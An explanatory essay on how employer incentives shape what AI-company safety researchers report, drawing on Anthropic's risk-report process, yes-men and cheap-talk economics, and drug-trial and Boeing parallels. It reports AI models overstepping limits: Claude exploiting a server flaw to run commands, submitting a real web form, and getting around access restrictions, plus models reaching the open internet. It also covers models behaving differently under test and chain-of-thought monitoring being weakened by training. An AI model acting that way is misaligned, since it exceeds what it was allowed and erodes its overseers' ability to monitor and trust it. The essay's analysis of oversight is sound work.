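# Incentives of AI researchers employed by AI companies, and the push for research transparency

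## What do AI companies' own researchers study, and who decides what becomes of it?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence also employ many of the people who study its dangers. These researchers test their employer's new models before release, investigate accidents, and measure how the technology affects its users and employment. Much of what governments and the public know about the risks of AI comes from them. But bad results can hurt the employer's sales, drive away investors or delay a launch, and the employer has a large say in whether anyone outside the company learns of the findings. Campaigners for research transparency want to reduce that control through freedom to publish, disclosure laws, protection for staff who speak out, and review by outsiders.

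The companies that matter most here are the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic because it has published its internal rules and many of its own mistakes. Disclosing this much can easily make a company look worse than one that discloses little.

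### The research that can bring bad news

Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and those for dangerous capabilities get the most attention. Researchers test such things as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They might set people a task with and without the model's help and compare the results. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, for example, does this sort of work, mainly on cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Frontier developers typically assess risk in two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the company has to spend money adding and testing safeguards, then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

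Other staff study whether models deceive users, sabotage tasks or pursue aims their developers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. They build artificial scenarios and read what the model does in them. Competent people can honestly disagree about how worrying the same transcript is. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic cautions that its estimates of how often a behaviour arises are rough, because its researchers were looking for interesting failures, and that a model may act differently when it recognises a test.

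Some research investigates things that have already gone wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

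Company researchers also study harm to users, such as whether long conversations with a chatbot deepen a person's delusions or dependence, and the economic question of which jobs the technology changes or removes. Both kinds of research draw on usage records and surveys. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), for example, drew on answers from 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about what they wanted from AI. This research has weaker formal protection than the other kinds. Anthropic's main safety policy covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to separate policies and research teams, so it does not require the company to publish a study finding that Claude harms lonely teenagers or junior accountants.

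### Why outsiders cannot simply do it themselves

Universities and independent institutes test AI models, often well, but they mostly test what they can buy, and the most capable models may not be for sale. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic revealed a system it calls Model 2, which is more capable than its Claude Mythos 5 and is kept for internal use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) highlighted that Model 2 found the root cause of 62.8% of a set of past research problems from inside the company, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Nobody could repeat that test without Anthropic's permission, because the company controls access to both the model and the problems.

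Usage records are just as hard to obtain. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that after some of Anthropic's models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations in which this had happened. An outsider with a normal customer account could not have found them.

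Training records may matter most. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. If training rewards or punishes the reasoning itself, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the text a poorer guide to what the model will do. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had repeatedly made this mistake by accident. It estimated, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that the error affected 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and smaller shares for several other models. The company had earlier believed that it had removed almost all such errors. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the outside safety group Redwood Research, makes the serious criticism that Anthropic's procedures were not good enough, based on the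 company's own earlier disclosures of similar errors.

Even a company that wants its results checked cannot always make that possible. Repeating an evaluation may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these requirements are often difficult to meet.

### One finding on its way out of the building

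Suppose a company's biologists find that its models may significantly help people trying to develop new biological or chemical weapons. This is close to a real case, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, describes how such a finding gets into a risk report. A risk report is a company's periodic written argument about how dangerous its models are, often with a fuller private version. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months.

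Researchers are the first to influence the result, because they choose the test. A model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers work to draw out its abilities. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for doing so, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Still, a researcher who skips those techniques will report in good faith that the model is weaker than it is. A team lead can ask for another run, change how much time the project gets, or decide that a result is too shaky to pass on. The policy has no rules for this stage. It assigns the assessment and the first draft to "internal subject matter experts" and leaves the rest to ordinary management.

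Colleagues then criticise the draft. Anthropic commits to seeking internal comments on weak methods and gaps in the evidence. For its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), it asked an internal Alignment Stress-Testing team to review the document and comment on whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate. For the August 2026 edition, it also had Claude review part of the assessment. Reviewers at this stage can improve a finding or persuade the researchers to drop it, but they cannot formally block it.

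The power to block rests higher up, with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who runs the policy. They give final approval, deciding whether the risk assessment is adequate and what follows for training or release. They can also delay a draft by sending it back. Anthropic has this officer where another company might have a safety committee, and the officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints that someone has broken it. That is a lot of responsibility for one person, although staff can complain instead to an executive outside the officer's chain of command. Complaints about the officer go to at least one board member.

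Decisions at this level involve a good deal of discretion. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that a new model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

After the executives approve the report, it normally goes, along with the internal feedback, to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that watches over the company's public mission. This is a useful safeguard, because an executive who overrules a worried researcher knows that the directors will see the researcher's concern in writing. But the directors and trustees must give their own approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a company's models add little danger given what its competitors are doing anyway.

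The public version comes last, and Anthropic may redact it for reasons that include but are "not limited to" obeying the law, protecting trade secrets, keeping dangerous information from spreading and guarding someone's privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees see the full text. Until July 2026 all staff with regular clearance were entitled to it; they now get a version with minimal redactions. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and is too heavily redacted for a reader to judge its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review but had not done so for the August report (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). One outside group reviewed a section of that report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment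 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The terms allowed Anthropic to veto the review, but the company removed nothing.

Anthropic did disclose the weapons finding. In its August report, it acknowledged that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but said they did not meet its threshold for novel weapons, The Next Web reported. Both statements could be true because the threshold had changed. It once covered AI that can "significantly help" such people, but since a revision in May 2026 it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The people who receive a finding can therefore change what they must do in response without altering the finding itself. Anthropic said it made the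 revision "to better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz thought the new wording reasonable for the main scenario but worried that it leaves out other routes to the same harm.

The tests in a risk report may also appear in a system card, which a company publishes with each model it releases to report its tests and safeguards. A system card focuses on that model, whereas Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered all the company's models, including those it runs only internally, and the safeguards around them. Anthropic also publishes standalone reports on incidents.

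A researcher may prefer to write a paper, but that process is much less transparent. Companies review their own researchers' papers, posts and talks before allowing them to be made public, which is called publication review. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no rules for this review, such as a deadline, a list of permitted objections or a right of appeal. Anthropic gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy and promises to protect those who use it. But blocking a study of layoffs would not breach the policy, so its researcher would have no breach to report.

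The company itself carries out the steps up to publication and makes most of the decisions about whether outsiders see the work. None of this is an audit, in which outsiders use non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against a standard.

### Falsified, softened, withheld or never looked for

People who distrust company research tend to speak of "suppression", a word that covers several different things, some easier to detect than others.

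Someone falsifies a finding by altering or inventing data to report a result they know to be untrue. This is the most serious charge and the easiest to prove, since the real data usually survive somewhere and colleagues have seen them. Mowshowitz criticizes much of the reasoning in the August report but does not accuse Anthropic of falsification.

Softening a finding means making it sound milder while keeping it accurate. An author can move an alarming number to an appendix, add caveats until the reader stops worrying, or pick the milder of two labels. In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz would have been inclined to say "medium", and noted that none of these terms seems to have a strict definition. Without strict definitions, nobody can show that a label is slightly too mild. Softening is also hard to distinguish from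 good editing, because some first drafts are alarmist.

A company can have decent reasons to withhold a finding. Anthropic's October incident report left out the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing holes in their systems. Other gaps are harder to assess. The contents page of the February report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]". Mowshowitz observed that the August report seems to include an item that Anthropic redacted in full, and the company described the failures it did disclose as a "representative sample". Yet some of the disclosed failures were very embarrassing. For almost a year Anthropic had run about 133 million exchanges with some 50,000 contractors without its biological-weapons filters, because the traffic carried an "internal use" flag. It is fair to conclude that Anthropic does not withhold everything awkward,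 but outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished items are worse.

The last possibility is that nobody looks. A team never runs the test, or never reads the logs, and the company can then truthfully state that it has found no problem. This can happen without anyone planning it, and it is the hardest of the four to detect because there is no memo for an employee to leak or a court to demand. The models that reached the open internet are an example. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, drew on Anthropic's own account in a letter to the company, which said that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic had the transcripts of its tests the whole time but only started going through them on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a comparable failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains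 that the company afterwards extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents.

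## Why would an honest researcher tell leaders what they want to hear?

Falsifying a finding requires dishonesty, but a researcher who softens a finding, withholds it or never looks for it may believe every word of the final report. Economists and psychologists have studied for decades how this happens. Nearly all of their evidence comes from ordinary workplaces, laboratory experiments and mathematical models, so it suggests what could go wrong in an AI company but doesn't show what has gone wrong.

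### When the manager's opinion is the yardstick

A company wants its researchers to work carefully, but it cannot easily see how careful they have been. If the truth comes out quickly, the company can pay for accuracy instead. It can check a weather forecast the next day, but it may have to wait years to check an estimate of the chance that a model will one day sabotage its developers. Meanwhile, a manager has to settle this year's bonus, and often she can compare the estimate only with her own opinion.

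The economist Canice Prendergast worked out the consequences of this in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). In the set-up, as the economist Robin Hanson describes it in his blog post *Why Yes Men*, a boss needs to estimate some number. The harder her employee works, the more accurate his estimate. She has a rougher estimate of her own. Nobody will ever learn more about the number, so she pays him according to how close his estimate is to hers.

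This works well as long as he has no idea what she thinks. His best guess about her estimate is then his best guess about the truth, so he works hard and reports what he finds. It starts to fail when he picks up a hint of her view.

Suppose the number is a danger score out of 100. The researcher's tests point to 60, but he has heard that his manager has about 30 in mind. Assume that his tests, her estimate and the rumour all contain independent errors of the same typical size, and that nobody had a strong view beforehand. He should give the rumour some weight, because her opinion contains information, and his honest estimate would be 50. But his best prediction of *her* estimate is 40, so he is better rewarded for reporting 40. He therefore gives the rumour twice the weight it deserves. She cannot fully correct for this, because she does not know exactly what he heard.

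A bigger bonus encourages a researcher to run better tests, but also to find out what his boss thinks. In Prendergast's theory, strong incentives therefore increase effort but reduce honesty, so a firm may do best to give up incentive pay and accept less effort. Prendergast also expects bosses to make more decisions themselves than they would if employees had no wish to conform.

Other economists have disputed how unavoidable this is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that an ideally designed contract can get both hard work and the truth, but an ordinary performance review is far from that ideal. *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* (2001) argues instead that firms full of yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government. That argument is reasonable for a firm that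 misjudges demand for its own product. It is much less reassuring about AI safety, where the harm may fall on outsiders or arrive years later, and the company that ignored a warning may be ahead of its rivals in the meantime.

Hanson objects that the theory doesn't match how bosses behave. It implies that a boss should hide her opinion until the last moment, because employees stop trying once they know it, but real bosses with yes men tend to make their views plain. Hanson suggests they do this because they have bosses too, who will think less of a manager whose staff disagree with her. Even a chief executive has investors and customers to impress, and one who has publicly promised a launch has told every researcher at the company which answer she wants.

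The obvious remedy is to score researchers objectively whenever the right answer eventually becomes known. For instance, a company can compare a researcher's forecast with whether outside testers broke a safeguard within a month of release. When the answer won't become known, the leader can at least wait to give her opinion until the researcher has put his in writing. Secrecy also has drawbacks. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (De Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) models a manager who can hide what she knows to make a worker try harder. The worker may then waste effort rediscovering it, and if he suspects her of hiding things, he works less hard even when she knows nothing.

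### How a test result can vanish

In a simpler example without rumours, a leader is 80% sure that a new model is safe. A researcher tests it with a method that is right 70% of the time, whether the model is safe or not, and the result is "unsafe".

Of 100 models in this position, 80 would be safe, and the test would wrongly flag 24 of them. The other 20 would be unsafe, and the test would correctly flag 14. So 24 of the 38 flagged models, or 63%, would be safe.

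Now suppose the company grades the researcher on whether his final verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", turns out to be right. He writes "safe" because that is the better bet. But he would also have written "safe" if the test had found nothing, when the chance of safety would have been 90%, so the leader can't tell from the report that the test found anything. The researcher hasn't lied, but he has left out that the finding raised the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 37%, which might well have been enough to stop the launch.

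A test that is right with probability *q* flags 80 × (1 − *q*) safe models and 20 × *q* unsafe ones, so most of the flagged models are unsafe only if *q* is greater than 0.8. The test can therefore change the report only if its accuracy exceeds the leader's confidence. If she were 95% sure, a test that was right 94% of the time would never change it.

The problem gets worse with more researchers. Suppose two teams run independent tests, each right 70% of the time, and both results are "unsafe". Together, the results cut the chance of safety to 42%, so the sensible verdict is "unsafe". But each team has seen only its own result, which is not enough to change the verdict, so each writes "safe". The leader hears two teams agree with her, even though she is probably wrong given their combined evidence.

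If a company grades researchers on whether they agree with its leader, even perfectly accurate tests don't remove the incentive to say what the leader wants to hear. When the leader believes a model is safe, a researcher who is certain that it is dangerous would still get a better grade for calling it safe.

In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins (2007) found that employees competing for promotion become yes men when their supervisor has a strong prior opinion and little information arrives afterwards. Both conditions hold for researchers at AI companies. The paper's remedies include having a committee evaluate employees, so that no single supervisor's opinion counts for so much, and giving a larger pay rise on promotion. The second remedy strengthens incentives, so not all economists think the cure is to weaken them.

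A simpler way to recover the lost test result is to ask the researcher for a probability instead of a verdict. He would then report 63% after a bad result and 90% after a good one, so the leader could tell which result he got. The company can also score his forecasts so that he does best by reporting what he believes. Under one common rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. A researcher who believes 63% expects a penalty of about 0.233 if he says so and about 0.261 if he repeats the leader's 80%. Scoring requires somebody to find out eventually whether the model was safe, but attaching the raw test result to every report doesn't.

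### Advice from someone with a stake

So far the researcher has cared about his grade, not the decision. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser who does care about the decision. He knows something the decision-maker does not, she acts on his message, and her action affects them both. He can say anything without penalty, and she cannot check it.

In the standard example, a model's true safety is between 0 (plainly dangerous) and 1 (perfectly safe), with every value equally likely. The leader wants to act on the true value. The researcher, who may own shares, wants her to treat the model as slightly safer than it is, and the size of this gap is his bias. If his bias is 0.05 and he knows the true value is 0.50, he wants her to act on 0.55. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the value she acts on and the value that person wants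 her to act on.

Even though the bias is small, he cannot credibly report exact figures. If she believed them, he would say 0.55. She would expect that and subtract 0.05, so he would say 0.60, and so on. He can still credibly send a few vague messages, each covering a range so wide that moving up to the next one would overshoot even what he wants.

Suppose the researcher has just two messages, "dangerous" and "safe", with the dividing line at *t*. The leader acts on the middle of the lower range, *t*/2, when she hears "dangerous", and on the middle of the upper range, (1 + *t*)/2, when she hears "safe". A researcher whose model is exactly on the line must find both messages equally good, so his target, *t* plus the bias, has to be halfway between her two actions. This puts the line at 0.5 minus twice the bias. With a bias of 0.05, the line is at 0.4. With a bias of 0.25, it is at zero, so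 no models are left in the "dangerous" range.

With more messages, by the same reasoning, each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias. *N* messages are possible only if 2 × bias × *N* × (*N* − 1) is less than 1. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the theory as a benchmark for the honesty of language models, and Dean's lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (2017), both derive this limit. At a bias of 0.05, three messages are possible because the expression equals 0.6, but four are not because it equals 1.2. The three ranges run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and from 0.47 to 1.

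| Researcher's bias | Most messages possible | Range covered by the most reassuring message | Share of the leader's average squared error that the advice removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0% |

A small bias does limited damage, because three vague messages still remove about four-fifths of the error. At a bias of 0.05, the worst news is fairly precise, while "it looks fine" covers more than half the scale. The leader therefore has good reason to believe a researcher who reports something he would rather not admit. She should be much more careful with his reassurance, which might describe an excellent model or a mediocre one.

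These figures are also the best case. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that there is always another stable outcome, called babbling, in which the adviser's words carry no information and the decision-maker ignores them. The words are only conventions, and Dean notes that the adviser could use the names of football teams instead. Readers of Anthropic's loosely defined risk labels likewise have to guess how wide a range each label covers.

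The researcher gains nothing from his bias. The leader allows for it, so on average he doesn't shift her decision, and his vague reports leave them both worse off. He would do better if he could commit to telling the exact truth. A researcher with a mild stake in the launch therefore has a selfish reason to want strict reporting rules.

The company can improve the advice by shrinking the stake. It can also require evidence that the leader can check, such as full transcripts, in which case the theory no longer applies. The leader can commit in advance to what she will do at each test score, although this helps less if she can later change the thresholds. Wolitzky describes a harsher method with two advisers. If their reports conflict, the leader does something both hate, such as postponing the launch and repeating all the work, which can make honesty the best policy for each. Wolitzky concedes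 that the method's assumptions are not necessarily realistic.

A direct line to the board helps if the researcher's aims are closer to the directors' than to the chief executive's, because he can then credibly tell the board more than he could tell her. If the directors want the launch even more than she does, he gains little. Witnesses also matter, and a risk report can have many, including directors, staff, customers and regulators. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) finds that adding witnesses to a conversation changes the speaker's effective bias, and with it the number of distinct messages that remain credible.

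### Not wanting to be the one to say it

These calculations leave out embarrassment. People dislike passing on bad news even when they have nothing to lose. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to rule out other explanations, such as an existing relationship between the two people or an obvious reward or punishment for the messenger. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, calls the effect a robust finding.

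*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, each with good or bad news for a stranger. No boss was watching the people who found the cards, and nobody could blame them for the news, but they still sent on more of the good news than the bad when the message was important. This difference did not appear for unimportant messages or in Madrid.

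Why people withhold bad news affects what a company should do about it. They may want to avoid being associated with the news, or they may want to spare the other person. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment with 309 people whose results fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a concern for appearances. It made no difference whether the recipient had contacted them face to face, by text or by email. If the same is true in an AI company, a law against retaliation will not help a researcher who feels sorry for a colleague who has spent a year on the model. Replacing the meeting with an email may not help either. A better approach is to remove the choice, for instance by automatically sending every test result to a fixed list of people. Psychologists have also found that people share bad news more readily with uninvolved third parties than with the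 person it concerns, which is another reason to have someone who did not build the model read the results.

However, fear does matter in ordinary workplaces. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that powerful forces in many organisations cause large numbers of employees to withhold information about problems. In a shorter article, *Sounds of Silence*, they reported that 85% of the working MBA students they interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. They also cited a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to speak openly. Employees tended to expect that speaking up would get them into trouble and change nothing.

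The belief that speaking up is pointless may be harder to change than the fear of punishment. NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* (2015) describes another study, of 40 employees at knowledge companies. Most had concerns about matters such as workflow or ethics that they had not raised with their supervisors, and futility was the third most common reason. The samples in these studies are small and the questions are broad. Keeping quiet once about a clumsy workflow is very different from hiding evidence that a model can help build a weapon. People may well speak up more when the stakes are higher, though the postcards suggest that they may not.

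Leaders can make employees less likely to stay silent. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* recommends convincing employees that the organisation wants to hear about problems and removing the worry that others will label them negatively. In practice, a leader has to visibly reward someone for bad news that hurt the leader's own interests. It helps to reward even false alarms, provided the work was good. The leader also has to reply, because a researcher whose first three memos went unanswered will probably not write a fourth.

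### Shares, deadlines and computing power

Researchers at frontier developers often have a lot of money at stake. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for talent pushed pay packages for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, with favourable vesting schedules. Under a vesting schedule, an employee gains full ownership of promised shares gradually, usually by staying at the company.

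Suppose a researcher holds $3 million in his company's shares. Reporting a problem would delay a launch and lower the company's value by 2%, which would cost him $60,000. Keeping quiet carries a 1% chance of a disaster that halves the company's value, which would cost him $15,000 on average. If he thought only of money, he would keep quiet. Neither figure includes the harm to people outside the company.

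Different numbers would reverse the answer, since a large enough risk of disaster gives a shareholder a strong reason to speak. A lot also depends on when he can sell. If he can sell soon after the launch, the loss from a disaster two years later falls on someone else. A company could weaken this incentive by paying safety staff mostly in cash, making them hold their shares for several years after leaving, or keeping launch dates out of their bonus targets. Few people think through their finances like this before writing a report. More likely, someone with $3 million at stake finds the reassuring reading of an ambiguous result a bit more convincing.

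A deadline can keep a finding out of a report without changing anyone's motives. Suppose the leader is again 80% sure that the model is safe, and a careful month of testing would be right 85% of the time. A bad result would then leave only a 41% chance of safety, and the researcher would write "unsafe". If the launch date leaves him one week and accuracy falls to 70%, the same result would still leave the model more likely safe than not, and he would write "safe". A deadline also shifts the burden of proof. Once the company has booked the announcement, people ask whether the evidence is strong enough to justify a delay instead of whether the model is safe. It would help to fix a minimum testing period before anybody picks the launch date, and to count an unfinished test against release.

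Managers can also control research less openly, through computing power. Experiments on the largest models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which the employer owns or rents. A manager who dislikes a project can give it fewer chips instead of forbidding it, and can truthfully say that other teams need them too. A researcher who will have to ask for chips again next quarter knows this when deciding how hard to press an unwelcome result. An outsider would need to see the records of who asked for what to tell whether a project lost chips because a manager disliked it or because there weren't enough.

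A researcher who feels pressure to please leaders cannot easily escape it by quitting, because he would lose the unreleased models and internal records that made his work possible. Safety teams would depend less on product managers if their yearly computing budget could be changed only with the board's approval. Giving outside researchers access would also help, since an employee who can continue the work elsewhere has less to fear from his manager.

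### Choosing questions that are safe to answer

All these pressures also affect a researcher before he has any results, because he can avoid a fight over a result by not running the study. For example, he might study whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but not whether the company's best customers are becoming dependent on the model. Both are respectable subjects, but only the second could produce a paper he would have to defend to the sales department.

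*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows the merits of several projects and recommends one to a decision-maker, who can also reject them all. They agree about which project is best, but he gives no weight to what she would gain by rejecting everything. When rejecting everything is moderately attractive to her, he recommends a project that will look good to her, even if both of them would be better off with another. A safety researcher who needs approval and chips is in a similar position. He may propose a tidy project that will be approved easily instead of a messier one that he and his manager would both, on reflection, find more valuable.

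Universities have tenure partly for this reason, so that a professor can spend five years on an unpopular question without risking their job. A company could imitate it with long contracts that a manager cannot end over a choice of topic. Prendergast's trade-off applies here too, because people with secure jobs and flat pay may work less hard. Tenure also would not give researchers the chips they need. More narrowly, a company could let someone other than the researcher's manager set part of the agenda. If the board or an outside panel names a few questions each year that the company must investigate, a researcher who reports bad news is doing what the board or panel asked for.

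### Researchers who joined to find problems

Many safety researchers would find this picture insulting. They took the job because they worry about AI, their work is to look for dangers, and a spectacular failure makes a better paper than a test that finds nothing wrong. Some also have the bargaining power to defy their executives, and Curi describes researchers at several frontier developers criticising company strategy in public.

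Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that an employee may defy instructions to seem able when only he knows how accurate his information is. One reader of Hanson's post had seen this more often than flattery, and explained that "a geek always wants to look smarter than a suit". A leader therefore needs to reward the evidence behind disagreement, because rewarding disagreement for its own sake will get her no-men, whose reports are no more informative than those of yes-men.

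The objection is strong against any claim that safety researchers can be bought, but it does less to show that their reports are reliable. In the example with the 70% test, the researcher cared only about being right, and the finding was still lost because the form had room for only one word. Crawford and Sobel's result also applies when a leader thinks a researcher leans towards alarm. His reassurances become precise and his warnings vague, and she discounts the warnings. A researcher who knows this may save his objections for the cases he is surest of, so that he doesn't become the person who always objects.

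Devotion to the mission can even lead a researcher to stay silent. If he believes his employer is the most careful frontier developer, he has an unselfish reason not to slow it down, because a delay might give the lead to a company he trusts less. He might therefore hesitate to report a damaging result even if he owned no shares.

Dedicated researchers would probably report a blatant danger whatever the consequences for themselves. A doubtful result from a rushed test is much more likely to go unreported. The researcher can tell himself, perhaps correctly, that it is most likely a false alarm, and the leader never learns that two other teams have dismissed doubtful results for the same reason.

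## How much does an employer's or sponsor's interest change findings?

Models of incentives predict which way a researcher will lean, but not how far. Measuring that requires comparing findings from researchers who have a stake in the answer with findings from researchers who don't. Medicine has by far the best data, because companies and universities run similar trials of similar drugs and most trial reports state who paid. There is much less evidence on AI, and most of it concerns which subjects researchers choose.

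### Drug trials

The main source is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues. Cochrane is an international organisation that pools medical studies. The review drew on 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the papers together covered more than 8,000 trials.

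| What the reviewers compared | How often it occurred in sponsored studies, relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 times | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 times | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 times | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
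| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 times | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, 63 or 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. This is a moderate effect. Even if sponsorship caused the whole difference, nearly four-fifths of the favourable sponsored results would have been favourable without it.

The result on harms is the most relevant to AI safety, but it is also the weakest. It rests on four papers, and its confidence interval is so wide that sponsored studies might be much more likely than others to find a product safe, or somewhat less likely. The review therefore provides fairly good evidence on whether sponsors exaggerate benefits, but almost none on whether they play down dangers.

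The reviewers checked whether sloppy trials by companies could explain the difference in findings, and concluded that they could not. Sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random, concealing the next assignment from the staff enrolling patients, following patients to the end and reporting all the outcomes. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

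These checks test whether a study answered its question properly, but a sponsor can influence the question. A company that compares its drug with a placebo instead of the best rival drug can run a flawless trial and still get a favorable result. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) lists the reviewers' possible routes for sponsor influence, including the framing of questions, the design, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. Similarly, an AI company's safety team could report accurate results from testing a model with blunt requests for dangerous help, which it refuses, without testing the tricks that real attackers use.

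Spin is the easiest of these for a reader to guard against. If conclusions matched results in 80 of 100 independent studies, they would match in only about 66 of 100 sponsored ones, so it makes sense to give a company's test results more weight than its summary of them.

Some of the gap may not come from bias, because a company usually pays for a big trial only when it already expects the drug to work, whereas a university may test a drug that is less likely to succeed. Lundh and colleagues still concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks cannot explain.

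More recent trials follow the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry money. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry funded entirely and 80% of those where it shared the cost. They also did so in 91% of trials with at least one industry author and 79% of those with none. These figures are probably too high for trials in general, because successful trials tend to attract more citations.

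### Boeing's in-house certifiers

Many of the researchers in sponsored drug trials work at universities or hospitals, so a closer parallel to an AI company's safety staff is the Boeing employees who certified the company's own aircraft. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets these "authorised representatives" check designs on its behalf. Boeing pays them, but their job is to represent the FAA's interests.

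In November 2016, at the height of work to certify the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its certification staff about pressure. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes them. More than 520 people took part. Of the authorised representatives who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group reported experiencing it more than once. In comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over having two roles.

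When Congress asked about this, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, replied that 97% of employees in the survey understood the process for reporting undue pressure. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how many felt pressured, and two in five of the representatives did. AI companies that point to their complaints procedures deserve the same scepticism.

Two Boeing MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA later sent Boeing two letters of investigation about potential undue pressure.

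It is harder to prove that pressure changed a particular judgement. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert did not work on most MAX aircraft. The alert was meant to tell pilots when the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air disagreed. Boeing decided that the fault did not affect safety and postponed the repair until 2020, and an authorised representative agreed. Boeing prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it. A faulty sensor of this kind appears to have contributed to the first MAX crash, in October 2018, and the alert was not working on that aircraft.

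The representative may have accepted the defect under pressure to please the company, as it appears, or may have honestly judged that it was not a safety problem. The FAA told Boeing in February 2019 that an FAA review board had also found that the missing alert "did not represent an unsafe condition". Outsiders face the same difficulty when they read an AI company's decision that a model is safe enough to release, and they usually can't see the internal emails.

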